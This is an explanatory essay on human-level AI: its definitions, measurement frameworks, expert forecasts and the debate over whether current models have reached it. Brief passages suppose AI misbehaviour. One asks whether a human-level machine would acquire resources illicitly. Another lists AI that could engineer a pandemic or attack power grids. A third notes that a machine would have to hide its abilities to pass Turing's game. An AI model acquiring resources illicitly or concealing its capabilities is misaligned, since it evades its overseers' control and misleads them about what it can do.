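# Human-level artificial intelligence: what it means, whether it could solve societal problems, and whether it could improve itself

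## What is human-level AI, and what is claimed for it?

Human-level artificial intelligence (HLAI) is artificial intelligence that performs about as well as people across most mental tasks. Such a system could draft a contract, plan a journey, understand a joke and learn an unfamiliar job. Narrow AI, by contrast, does only one kind of task, though it may do that task far better than any person.

Narrow AI has the longer record. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, and IBM ranks it above all human scientists at that task in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*. But Deep Blue could not play draughts, which a human chess player can take up just by learning the rules, and AlphaFold cannot write a letter. The AI researcher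 Ben Goertzel writes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that a practical sign of a narrow system is that, after a small change in context or task, somebody usually has to reprogram it before it works as well as it did.

AI systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do and in how well they do them. A single scale running from calculators through people to superhuman machines mixes up the two. George Musser's *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) illustrates the distinction with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (the kind of program behind today's chatbots). Those models were barely articulate, but they were general, because people could give them almost any request and get some sort of answer.

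Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, turned the same idea into a table, with performance down the side and generality across the top. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapts the table, placing Deep Blue in the narrow column at the "virtuoso" level, AlphaFold one row higher at "superhuman", and calculator software in the bottom row, as no AI at all. Musser and the table disagree about whether calculators count as AI, but not about whether they are narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five degrees of generality, the highest being a system that can do everything people do with their minds. HLAI needs a good deal of both breadth and skill, so a chess program that only got better at chess would come no closer to it.

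### Language models and agents

Most current evidence about HLAI concerns large language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network is given the openings of passages from an enormous body of text, and it assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. In symbols, it lowers the average value of −log *p*(next word | preceding words), which is smaller when the network gives the correct word a higher probability. To produce text, the program picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the network again.

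A model at this stage only continues documents. Developers therefore train it further, rewarding responses that follow instructions and solutions that are correct. Many current models also write out long working before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they can use more computation for it.

Musser reports an explanation from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, of how training on a narrow task, predicting the next word, can produce general abilities. To predict text well, a network has to acquire grammar and also a good deal of knowledge about the world. Reliably completing a sentence about the capital of Peru takes some geography, and completing the last line of a worked sum takes some arithmetic. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. In people, brain damage can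 take away speech but leave intact the ability to do mathematics, play chess or compose music, whereas in language models, he says, there is no clear line between linguistic abilities and reasoning.

An agent is a language model placed inside other software so that it can act. The user sets a goal, and the model writes out a next step, such as a request to search the web, run a program or edit a file. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's text, which the model uses to write the next step. This repeats, sometimes for hours, until the model marks the task as finished or the budget runs out. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, note that agents may also call on other AI systems. They recommend testing the whole system, tools included, but acknowledge that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on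 the software around it, as does any score an agent earns.

### Four names

Writers have used several names for machines of this kind, and the names are not equivalent.

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle distinguished "strong" AI from "weak" AI. Weak AI is the view that computers are powerful tools for studying the mind, while strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. Strong AI in this sense does not directly concern performance, so a computer could match people at every task without settling whether it is a mind. Engineers borrowed the term anyway. In *The Future of Work*, the Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson uses "strong AI" for the goal of automating every cognitive or physical task that humans can perform, and "weak AI" for the more modest goal of helping people perform them. The EA Forum's reference page *Artificial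 intelligence* warns that "strong AI" can now mean almost any related idea, including superintelligence.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, traces the first scientific discussion of human-level machine intelligence to a lecture that Alan Turing gave in 1947. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy also explains what he thought was missing from the programs of his own day. His example is an examiner who asks physics students to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer uses air pressure, but a student might drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the figure. Nobody can list in advance all the everyday knowledge that might be relevant to marking these answers. McCarthy observes that in nearly all AI work a person had decided beforehand which facts the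 program should consider, whereas a human-level program would have to decide that for itself. He complained that many colleagues had redefined the field to leave that decision to people. In a 2005 talk, *The Logical Road to Human Level AI*, he still called human-level AI the eventual goal of AI research, and in the same year Nilsson used the phrase in the title of an article.

The laboratories now mostly prefer the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, which was coined twice independently. Mark Gubrud used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), while writing about arms races, to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could take a human's place in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. He added that these systems need not be conscious, so his notion differs greatly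 from Searle's.

A few years later, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought this title too controversial and asked friends for a better one in "2002 or so". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001.) The editors had considered "strong AI" but disliked it, partly because of Searle's use of the term and partly because it implied that a chess program like Deep Blue was "weak AI", which seemed unfair. Goertzel was not wholly satisfied with "general" either, because every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

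The meaning of AGI has since changed, and Musser finds that many people now use the term for something well beyond human ability, or even for consciousness. AI met some of the older definitions several years ago, but today's systems still lack faculties that others require.

The usual word for ability well beyond the human level is "superintelligence". Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", explicitly including general wisdom and social skills. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, set a higher bar, requiring a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The range between an ordinary person and that standard is very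 wide, and much confusion comes from arguments that shift from one end of it to the other.

### Two claims, and why parity is not enough

People make two large claims for HLAI. One is that it would make or recommend better decisions than people do on social questions, such as how to fix a failing pension system or settle a disputed border. The argument is that it would foresee the effects of each option more accurately and weigh the interests at stake more fairly.

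The other claim is that human-level AI would design better AI, with each system helping to build a more capable successor. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that such a series of systems could far surpass human ability and bring rapid technological change.

Laboratories usually make a milder social claim. Burnell and colleagues say only that AGI could "help solve some of humanity's most pressing problems", which is compatible with people making all the decisions. Genewein and colleagues warn that even a superintelligence might not cure ageing or return the climate to its pre-industrial state. They take the idea of self-improvement more seriously. If AI speeds up AI research, that research produces faster, more capable and more numerous AI systems, which may speed it up again. They leave open how far this loop would run before something slowed it.

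An AI that matches people would not necessarily be able to solve societal problems or improve itself. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The world already has billions of people at about that level, and its social problems persist, so one more adviser of ordinary judgement would not change much. The median adult also cannot design a language model, which is work for trained specialists. To do either, a human-level system must be better than humans at the relevant skill or have other advantages that let it achieve more with ordinary skill.

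Both are quite possible. Today's models already surpass people in many respects, so Genewein and colleagues argue that the first system to reach the median on most tasks will be well above it on many of them. Gubrud saw the importance of the other advantages in 1997: "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability." A machine that could reason like a person would do so without tiring or taking breaks, and would have direct access to databases and fast processors. Its owners could copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of education.

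*From AGI to ASI* contains a fuller list, with six advantages of digital over biological minds:

- Input and output speed. A current language model can take in several books in seconds.
- Internal processing speed. More computing power allows a system to think faster, or to pursue more lines of thought at once.
- Memory. A digital system can hold far more in working memory than a person can, and today's models have already memorized large parts of the internet.
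- Independence from any one machine. The same system can move to a faster or more economical computer, or spread itself over several.
- Exact copying. A copy includes everything the original has learned, and operators can store it, restart it or run it in whatever numbers they need.
- Shared experience. Many copies can pool what they learn, in some cases by exchanging the adjustments to their networks directly. (There is a catch: watching a record of someone else's decisions does not always teach a system how to make its own.)

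All six grow as computing power grows. The same report estimates that each year hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms get about 3 times as much out of the same computation. Together these multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, enough to run more copies of a system than there are people on Earth for every copy that runs today. This is an extrapolation, and each of the three factors is uncertain.

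Biological minds may have some advantages over digital systems. Analogue computation, which brains are thought to rely on, could in principle use less energy, and a digital system has to convert signals between analogue and digital form whenever it interacts with the physical world. Genewein and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people have had to form deep and economical models of the world and of one another because they can communicate only slowly. On this argument, a machine that exchanges data much faster is not under the same pressure and may never form such models. Training on human writing seems to pass on at least some of them, but it is unclear whether it passes on enough.

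The six advantages also support the claim about self-improvement more than the claim about societal problems. Much AI research can be split into experiments and pieces of code that many copies can work on at once, so greater speed and more copies lead fairly directly to more research, at least until computers for the experiments run short. Speed and memory also help with social judgement, since a system can take in every submission to a public inquiry, which no minister can do. But it is much less clear that more copies would help, because a thousand copies of one adviser have the same blind spots, and their agreement is worth little more than the opinion of one.

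## How can "human level" be defined and measured?

In September 2026, shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. Researchers have proposed many tests, and a system can pass some easily and fail others badly, partly because the tests compare machines with different people, on different tasks and under different conditions.

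### Choices behind every definition

AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, starts from the loose idea of a machine that can do roughly everything a human can, and lists the questions this leaves open.

"Human" might mean the median adult, a trained professional or the best person alive. Genewein and colleagues use the median adult. That is a low bar for specialised skills, since the median adult cannot speak Finnish or read an X-ray, and a machine with slight ability in either would pass. Matching the best person alive at every skill is a very high bar, because nobody comes near it. The standard also changes over time because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, people become more capable as their tools and textbooks improve. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues avoid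 this problem by comparing machines with individual people of today.

Definitions also differ in which tasks they include. Some cover only mental work, whereas Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should be able to enter an ordinary home and make coffee. Others cover only paid work, which leaves out raising one's own child or settling a quarrel between friends. Even for paid work, it is unclear what counts as doing the job. AI Impacts imagines machines that replace every hairdresser and give slightly worse haircuts at a far lower price. If that falls short of human level, machines could replace everybody without ever reaching it. If it counts, a machine may only need to make something that buyers prefer, which many ordinary machines already do. A definition that requires machines to take over every job completely is too strict, because a few customers may always want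 a human waiter.

Human level can also be defined with or without regard to cost. A machine that did one person's work for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level if cost were ignored, but useless to an employer. AI Impacts thinks both definitions matter, for different arguments. Human level at any cost is enough to raise the questions of how people would react to such a machine and whether it would acquire resources illicitly. Human level at human cost is the relevant standard for wages, economic growth and the idea that ordinary AI research could speed up into an intelligence explosion.

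Tools further complicate the comparison, because people usually take psychological tests without a computer, while agents usually work with one. Burnell and colleagues propose giving human volunteers the same instructions and tools as the machine. Even then, the surrounding software can change the machine's score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. The required reliability can matter just as much. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that the length of task GPT-6 can handle alone drops from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%.

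Few definitions settle all of these points. One of the more careful is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It requires a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, based on 2025 performance. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is specific enough for forecasters to use, but it doesn't state how reliable the system must be.

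### Imitation and employment

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing proposed a game in place of a definition of intelligence. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and must decide which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a machine would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges mistook the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations.

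Turing's imitation game can cover any subject, so it tests some generality. Its main weakness is that it rewards a machine for resembling a person. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks the machine to add two numbers, and it waits about thirty seconds before giving a wrong answer. A machine that is better than people at arithmetic has to hide that ability to pass. Five minutes of conversation also reveals little about whether a system could finish a month's work, and the result depends on how shrewd the interrogator is.

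Nilsson's 2005 article proposed replacing this game with an "employment test". A machine passes if it can acceptably do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs it can do measures progress towards human-level AI. The result is graded and tied to something people care about. However, the fraction could be the same whether engineers had built a thousand narrow machines, one for each job, or the single system Nilsson wanted, which people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs.

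The best-known definition of this kind comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted by METR, an organisation that tests AI models: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to hours, wages or the number of occupations, and these would give different answers. A deeper difficulty is that the value of work depends on who else can do it. When machines take over a task, its price tends to fall and people move to other work, as happened in farming. AI could therefore take over most of the paid work of 2018 and still never do most of the paid work being done at any given time. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by fixing the year, but the list of tasks then slowly goes out of date.

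OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also used a purely financial definition, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replies that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. The definition had legal consequences for a time, because the companies' contract contained a clause that AGI would trigger. Huxiu reports that the companies have since replaced that clause with a fixed term, and that Brockman now describes AGI as more of a mission, or a spiritual concept.

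### Learning efficiency and universal intelligence

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a poor guide to intelligence. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, engineers can produce almost any level of skill at a fixed task. A student who plays chess decently after two lessons shows more ability to learn than one who needs two years, even if they end up playing equally well. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, its score on one task is

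skill reached × difficulty of generalisation ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over a range of tasks. "Difficulty of generalisation" means how far the task differs from what the system has already met. A system thus scores well if it becomes skilled at something really new after little practice and with little built in.

Chollet also designed a test, ARC, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The current version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the solver in an environment without instructions, where it has to discover both the goal and how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisers count actions as well as completed levels to measure how much experience the system needed. Astra used fewer actions than the median person in the comparison group on 96% of levels.

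This comes closer than a school exam to measuring what people mean by learning quickly. Its main weakness is the denominator of Chollet's fraction, because nobody can measure how much relevant knowledge a language model has absorbed from a large part of the internet. A low number of actions may therefore reflect fast learning or long preparation. The puzzles are also a small sample of the things people learn, and ARC Prize itself warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

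A more ambitious definition drops the human comparison altogether. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that an agent's intelligence is its expected success across every environment a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting more than complicated ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

The symbols have the following meanings.

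- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that returns an observation and a reward after each action.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen reference computer.
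- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. If an agent earns the maximum reward of 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second, the two add slightly less than 0.001 to its score. The rules for writing programs ensure that the weights sum to no more than 1, so the total score lies between 0 and 1.

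No computer can calculate this score exactly, because no program can work out K in general. If one could, somebody could use it to write a second program, only a few thousand bits long, that goes through all possible descriptions in order and outputs the first with a complexity above a million bits. But by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can produce that description, which is a contradiction. Running all the shorter programs to see what they produce would not help, since some never stop and there is no general method for identifying those. The infinite number of terms in the sum is a further obstacle.

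Researchers can still approximate the formula. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a test that generates interactive environments by a set procedure and suits agents of very different speeds. But the formula's weights depend on which reference computer researchers choose, and a different choice can change which of two agents scores higher. Nobody knows what a person would score either, so researchers cannot use the formula to locate human level. Genewein and colleagues use it informally, to support the idea that intelligence varies continuously.

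### Profiles and levels of ability

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed that theory by giving people many different mental tests and finding which tests the same people tended to do well on. Each group of related tests points to a broad ability, such as reasoning or visual processing. Their framework has ten abilities worth ten points each, and a system that earns all 100 points is an AGI.

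| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could retain new experience. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia". They say developers work around it by feeding a model long records of earlier work, which takes a lot of computation and does not scale to weeks of experience. In August 2026, their website for the framework still gave no score for any later model.

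The framework's great strength is its detail. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, credits it with fixing the ten abilities in advance, so that no developer can pass by excelling only at the few that suit its system. The paper also finds that the definition leaves unclear whether a system only has to perform well when prompted or must also act on its own.

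The total is harder to defend. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage. Speed brings it nine points, but Reynolds doubts that something unable to retain new information deserves to be called generally intelligent at all. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging. With ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, it uses the generalised mean

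[(s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the lowest scores pull the result down more, until in the limit only the weakest ability counts. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, so a single zero makes the result zero. The paper averages the results for values of p between −1 and 1, which lowers GPT-5's score to about 24%. The right value of p depends on how far one ability can make up for another, which varies by job. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their total can mislead and recommend reporting all ten scores.

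Tests designed for people may also be poor measures of a machine's ability. Psychologists can use a vocabulary test as evidence of wider ability because people who score well on it tend to do well on other mental tasks. A machine that has memorised the dictionary could score well without being able to do those other tasks.

*Levels of AGI* grades performance against skilled adults instead of setting a single pass mark. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Below these is "emerging", the level of an unskilled person, where Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023. To count as general, a system must perform at the stated level on "a wide range" of non-physical tasks. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, objects that this phrase is vague. Almost any dispute about whether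 a model is competent or emerging could depend on which tasks are in the range.

Google DeepMind's later proposal, by Burnell and colleagues, fills that gap with a list of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, and executive functions include planning and holding back an unhelpful response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. The list does not include mathematics and general knowledge, which make up a fifth of the Hendrycks score, as separate faculties. Speed is measured separately because it depends partly on hardware.

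Researchers would test a system on each faculty alongside a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, using several kinds of task that the developers have never seen. They would then report the percentage of people that the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real settings, while one below it on even a single faculty would probably struggle in some. The method gives no total score, and there are no results yet. Burnell and colleagues find that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks, and advise employers to test a system on the actual job as well.

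### One system judged by each definition

The definitions would give very different ratings to a system that can prove theorems few mathematicians could, forgets everything when a session ends and cannot run a shop. Such a system is plausible. Huxiu describes an AI running a shop in San Francisco that fell behind with the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

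| Definition | Result | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Probably passes a short test | A judge who returned the next day would notice the forgetting |
| Employment | Partial credit | It can do self-contained technical work, but few whole jobs |
| OpenAI's charter | Fails | It is not highly autonomous, and most paid work builds on earlier work |
| Learning efficiency | Could score high or low | Proving theorems does not show how much practice it needed |
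| Universal intelligence | Unknown | Nobody can calculate the score |
| Ten-ability score | At most 90 out of 100 | It earns nothing for memory storage |
| Levels of AGI | Narrow "virtuoso" or better in mathematics | Its general level depends on which other tasks count |
| DeepMind's profile | Significant weakness | It falls below the human median on memory |

The ten-ability score shows that a single number may be a poor summary of what a system can do. If the system earns full marks for nine abilities and zero for memory storage, it scores 90, which looks nearly human. Yet the geometric mean of its marks is zero, and an employer could not leave it in charge of anything that lasted longer than a session. The failure at shopkeeping barely affects the score, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised economic know-how.

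If all the practice and testing take place in one session, the learning test can't detect whether a system forgets what it learned before the next session. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, such forgetting would lower the system's score considerably, at least in principle, because the agent collects reward over one long interaction and would have to keep relearning the same lessons.

Which results matter depends on what the system will be used for. A buyer who wants mathematical proofs can ignore most of the table, but the memory result would matter more than all the mathematics results to someone deciding whether to put the system in charge of a ministry.

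### How the wording moves forecasts

Definitions also affect predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. In autumn 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. It asked one random group about the time when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and another about the time when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both versions told respondents to consider only what was feasible and to ignore advantages that come from being human, such as eligibility for a jury.

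Each respondent gave three combinations of year and probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each set of answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks in 2047, but did not reach 50% for all occupations until 2116. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, the gap makes little sense, because machines that could do every task could do every occupation.

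The gap appeared in more than one survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported answers from 352 researchers, who put full automation of labour 122 years away and the all-tasks version about 45 years away. In 2022 the dates were 2164 for full automation of labour and 2060 for the all-tasks version.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the two versions of the question produced such different answers. Respondents may have thought of occupations as including physical work, or may have had in mind the time it would take employers to adopt the machines, despite the instructions. Only respondents to the tasks version were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those given the occupations version first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder.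 Because respondents were assigned at random, differences between the groups are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Even the form of the answer affected the estimates. Respondents who named the year by which the all-tasks milestone would have a given probability gave answers that implied a 50% chance in 17 years. For those who instead gave the probability for a given year, the implied time was 34 years.

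These surveys are now mainly of historical interest. The 2023 respondents thought AI would need 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. The AGI Society reports that about three years later, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution, generated by one of its models, to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Early this year, however, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. It puts the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power in the 2030s.

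*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) presents polls from 2012 and 2013 with an overall median of 2040 for "high-level machine intelligence", the same term that Grace and colleagues use. But the older polls defined it as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar than Grace and colleagues' standard of beating human workers at every task. Readers therefore cannot tell from the two dates whether experts became more or less optimistic.

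The Forecasting Research Institute used its detailed definition to collect forecasts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of past predictions) in 2047. Because the 2050 date depends on that assumption, the experts' two medians together imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The experts were also predicting when other panellists would agree, which might be some time after a system first met the definition.

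In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a different milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", would likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. A system could reach it while remaining poor at many other occupations. The gap of more than twenty years between the two forecasts is only partly due to the different definitions, since these forecasters also hold different views about AI and had seen six more months of evidence. The two dates do not contradict each other, but they would seem to if a newspaper reported both as forecasts of "AGI".

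### Is human level the right target?

Some critics think human level should no longer be the goal. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that trying to imitate people had distracted AI research from more useful aims. They later compared AI research with the pursuit of flight, where inventors succeeded after they stopped copying birds and studied lift.

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson objected to the goal of human-level AI because of its social effects. He argued that machines built to do what people already do tend to replace workers and weaken their bargaining power, whereas machines that do new things can make workers more valuable. He later joined Hendrycks in defining AGI by comparison with an educated adult. These positions are compatible because researchers can measure a machine against people without building it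 to replace them.

AI Impacts argues that if a machine has to match people at every skill, it won't count as human-level until its weakest skill catches up, and predictions about human-level AI may come true before then. A looser standard, such as being worth as much to an employer as a person, could be met too early. Companies already pay more for some microscopes than for a worker, but people don't expect those microscopes to reshape society.

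Hendrycks and colleagues defend a human standard, but they also list several kinds of AI that could matter greatly and could arrive before or after AGI. One could engineer a pandemic virus, another could attack power grids, and a third could do all AI research without human help. A single weakness in another area would not protect against such dangers, since a system with no long-term memory for stories or films might still design a virus.

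Comparing machines with humans has practical advantages. People are the only known example of broad general intelligence, psychologists have spent a century learning to test them, and most workplaces are built around what they can do. A government deciding whether to trust a machine's advice also needs to know whether that advice is better than what its current advisers give. To find out, it would have to compare them on the decisions in question, because an average over ten abilities would not show which is better at those decisions. For self-improvement, the machine should be compared with AI researchers, and it could surpass them at AI research while still being unable to run a shop.

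## Have today's AI systems reached human level?

In February 2026, four researchers from the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that today's AI systems have reached human level. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the mental tasks a human can do. They argue by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. For example, people conclude that a colleague understands algebra after talking to her and watching her solve problems, because understanding is the best explanation for her success. Chen and colleagues think machines should be judged the same way, with no single test deciding the matter.

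In an article for the university, Erika Johnson describes three levels of evidence in Chen and colleagues' argument. The "Turing-test" level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The "expert" level requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The "superhuman" level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading language models had already reached the expert level, and that the superhuman level should not be required because few humans reach it.

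The evidence at the Turing-test level includes the 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. A perfect imitation of a person would be chosen only about half the time. GPT-4.5 did better because it matched the judges' idea of how people chat more closely than the real people did, which is different from being as capable as they were.

Chen and colleagues also answer ten objections. One is that language models set no goals of their own and act only when a user gives them a task. They accept that this is true of current models but deny that intelligence requires autonomy, comparing a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, replies that general intelligence may well require forming new goals in new situations, and that the comparison does not rule this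 out.

Another objection is that models have no bodies. Chen and colleagues point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that this did not make him less intelligent. They see the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. Daniel Story, another commenter, finds this puzzling because their own definition refers to what humans can do, which includes controlling a body.

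A third objection is that models need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as one who took a single year. Chollet takes almost the opposite view, that the faster learner is more intelligent. Which view is right hardly matters for a job that never changes, but it matters a good deal for one in which staff have to master something new every few months.

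### Is behaviour enough?

Several critics reject the comparison between people and machines on which the argument rests. *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature* by Vannacci (2026), argues that only the human mind is a black box. Scientists do not fully understand how it produces behaviour, and the concept of intelligence comes from the human case. Engineers designed language models, however, and know that they work by statistical prediction of the next word. On Vannacci's view, this mechanism explains what the models do without any need to invoke intelligence.

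But knowing how engineers trained a network is different from knowing what the trained network does when it solves a problem. Leon Bergen, one of the four researchers, says nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci would accept a machine as intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. This requirement is strange, because a complete explanation of the brain would not show that people had never been intelligent.

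The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, imagines a look-up table that pairs every possible typed conversation with a sensible reply. It could do any task Turing's interrogator might set, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin accepts that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but says it still proves that good behaviour does not guarantee intelligence. He adds that how the behaviour arose is relevant evidence. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but ought to look more closely after learning that many people have been making convincing imitation fruit.

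Chen and colleagues can accept the point about the table, because they claim only that intelligence is the best explanation of the behaviour, and no real computer contains such a table. The fruit example is a bigger problem for them. Language models learn from human writing, so imitation is a plausible alternative explanation for their fluent conversation. But imitation explains new mathematics much less well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem with no human proof to imitate.

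Other critics cite behavioural evidence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The models' final ratings often agreed with people's. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even if the material flagged the uncertainty. The experiment dates from 2025, so newer models may behave differently. If they do not, anyone who checks only whether the ratings match will miss the models' overconfidence, which is a serious fault in an adviser.

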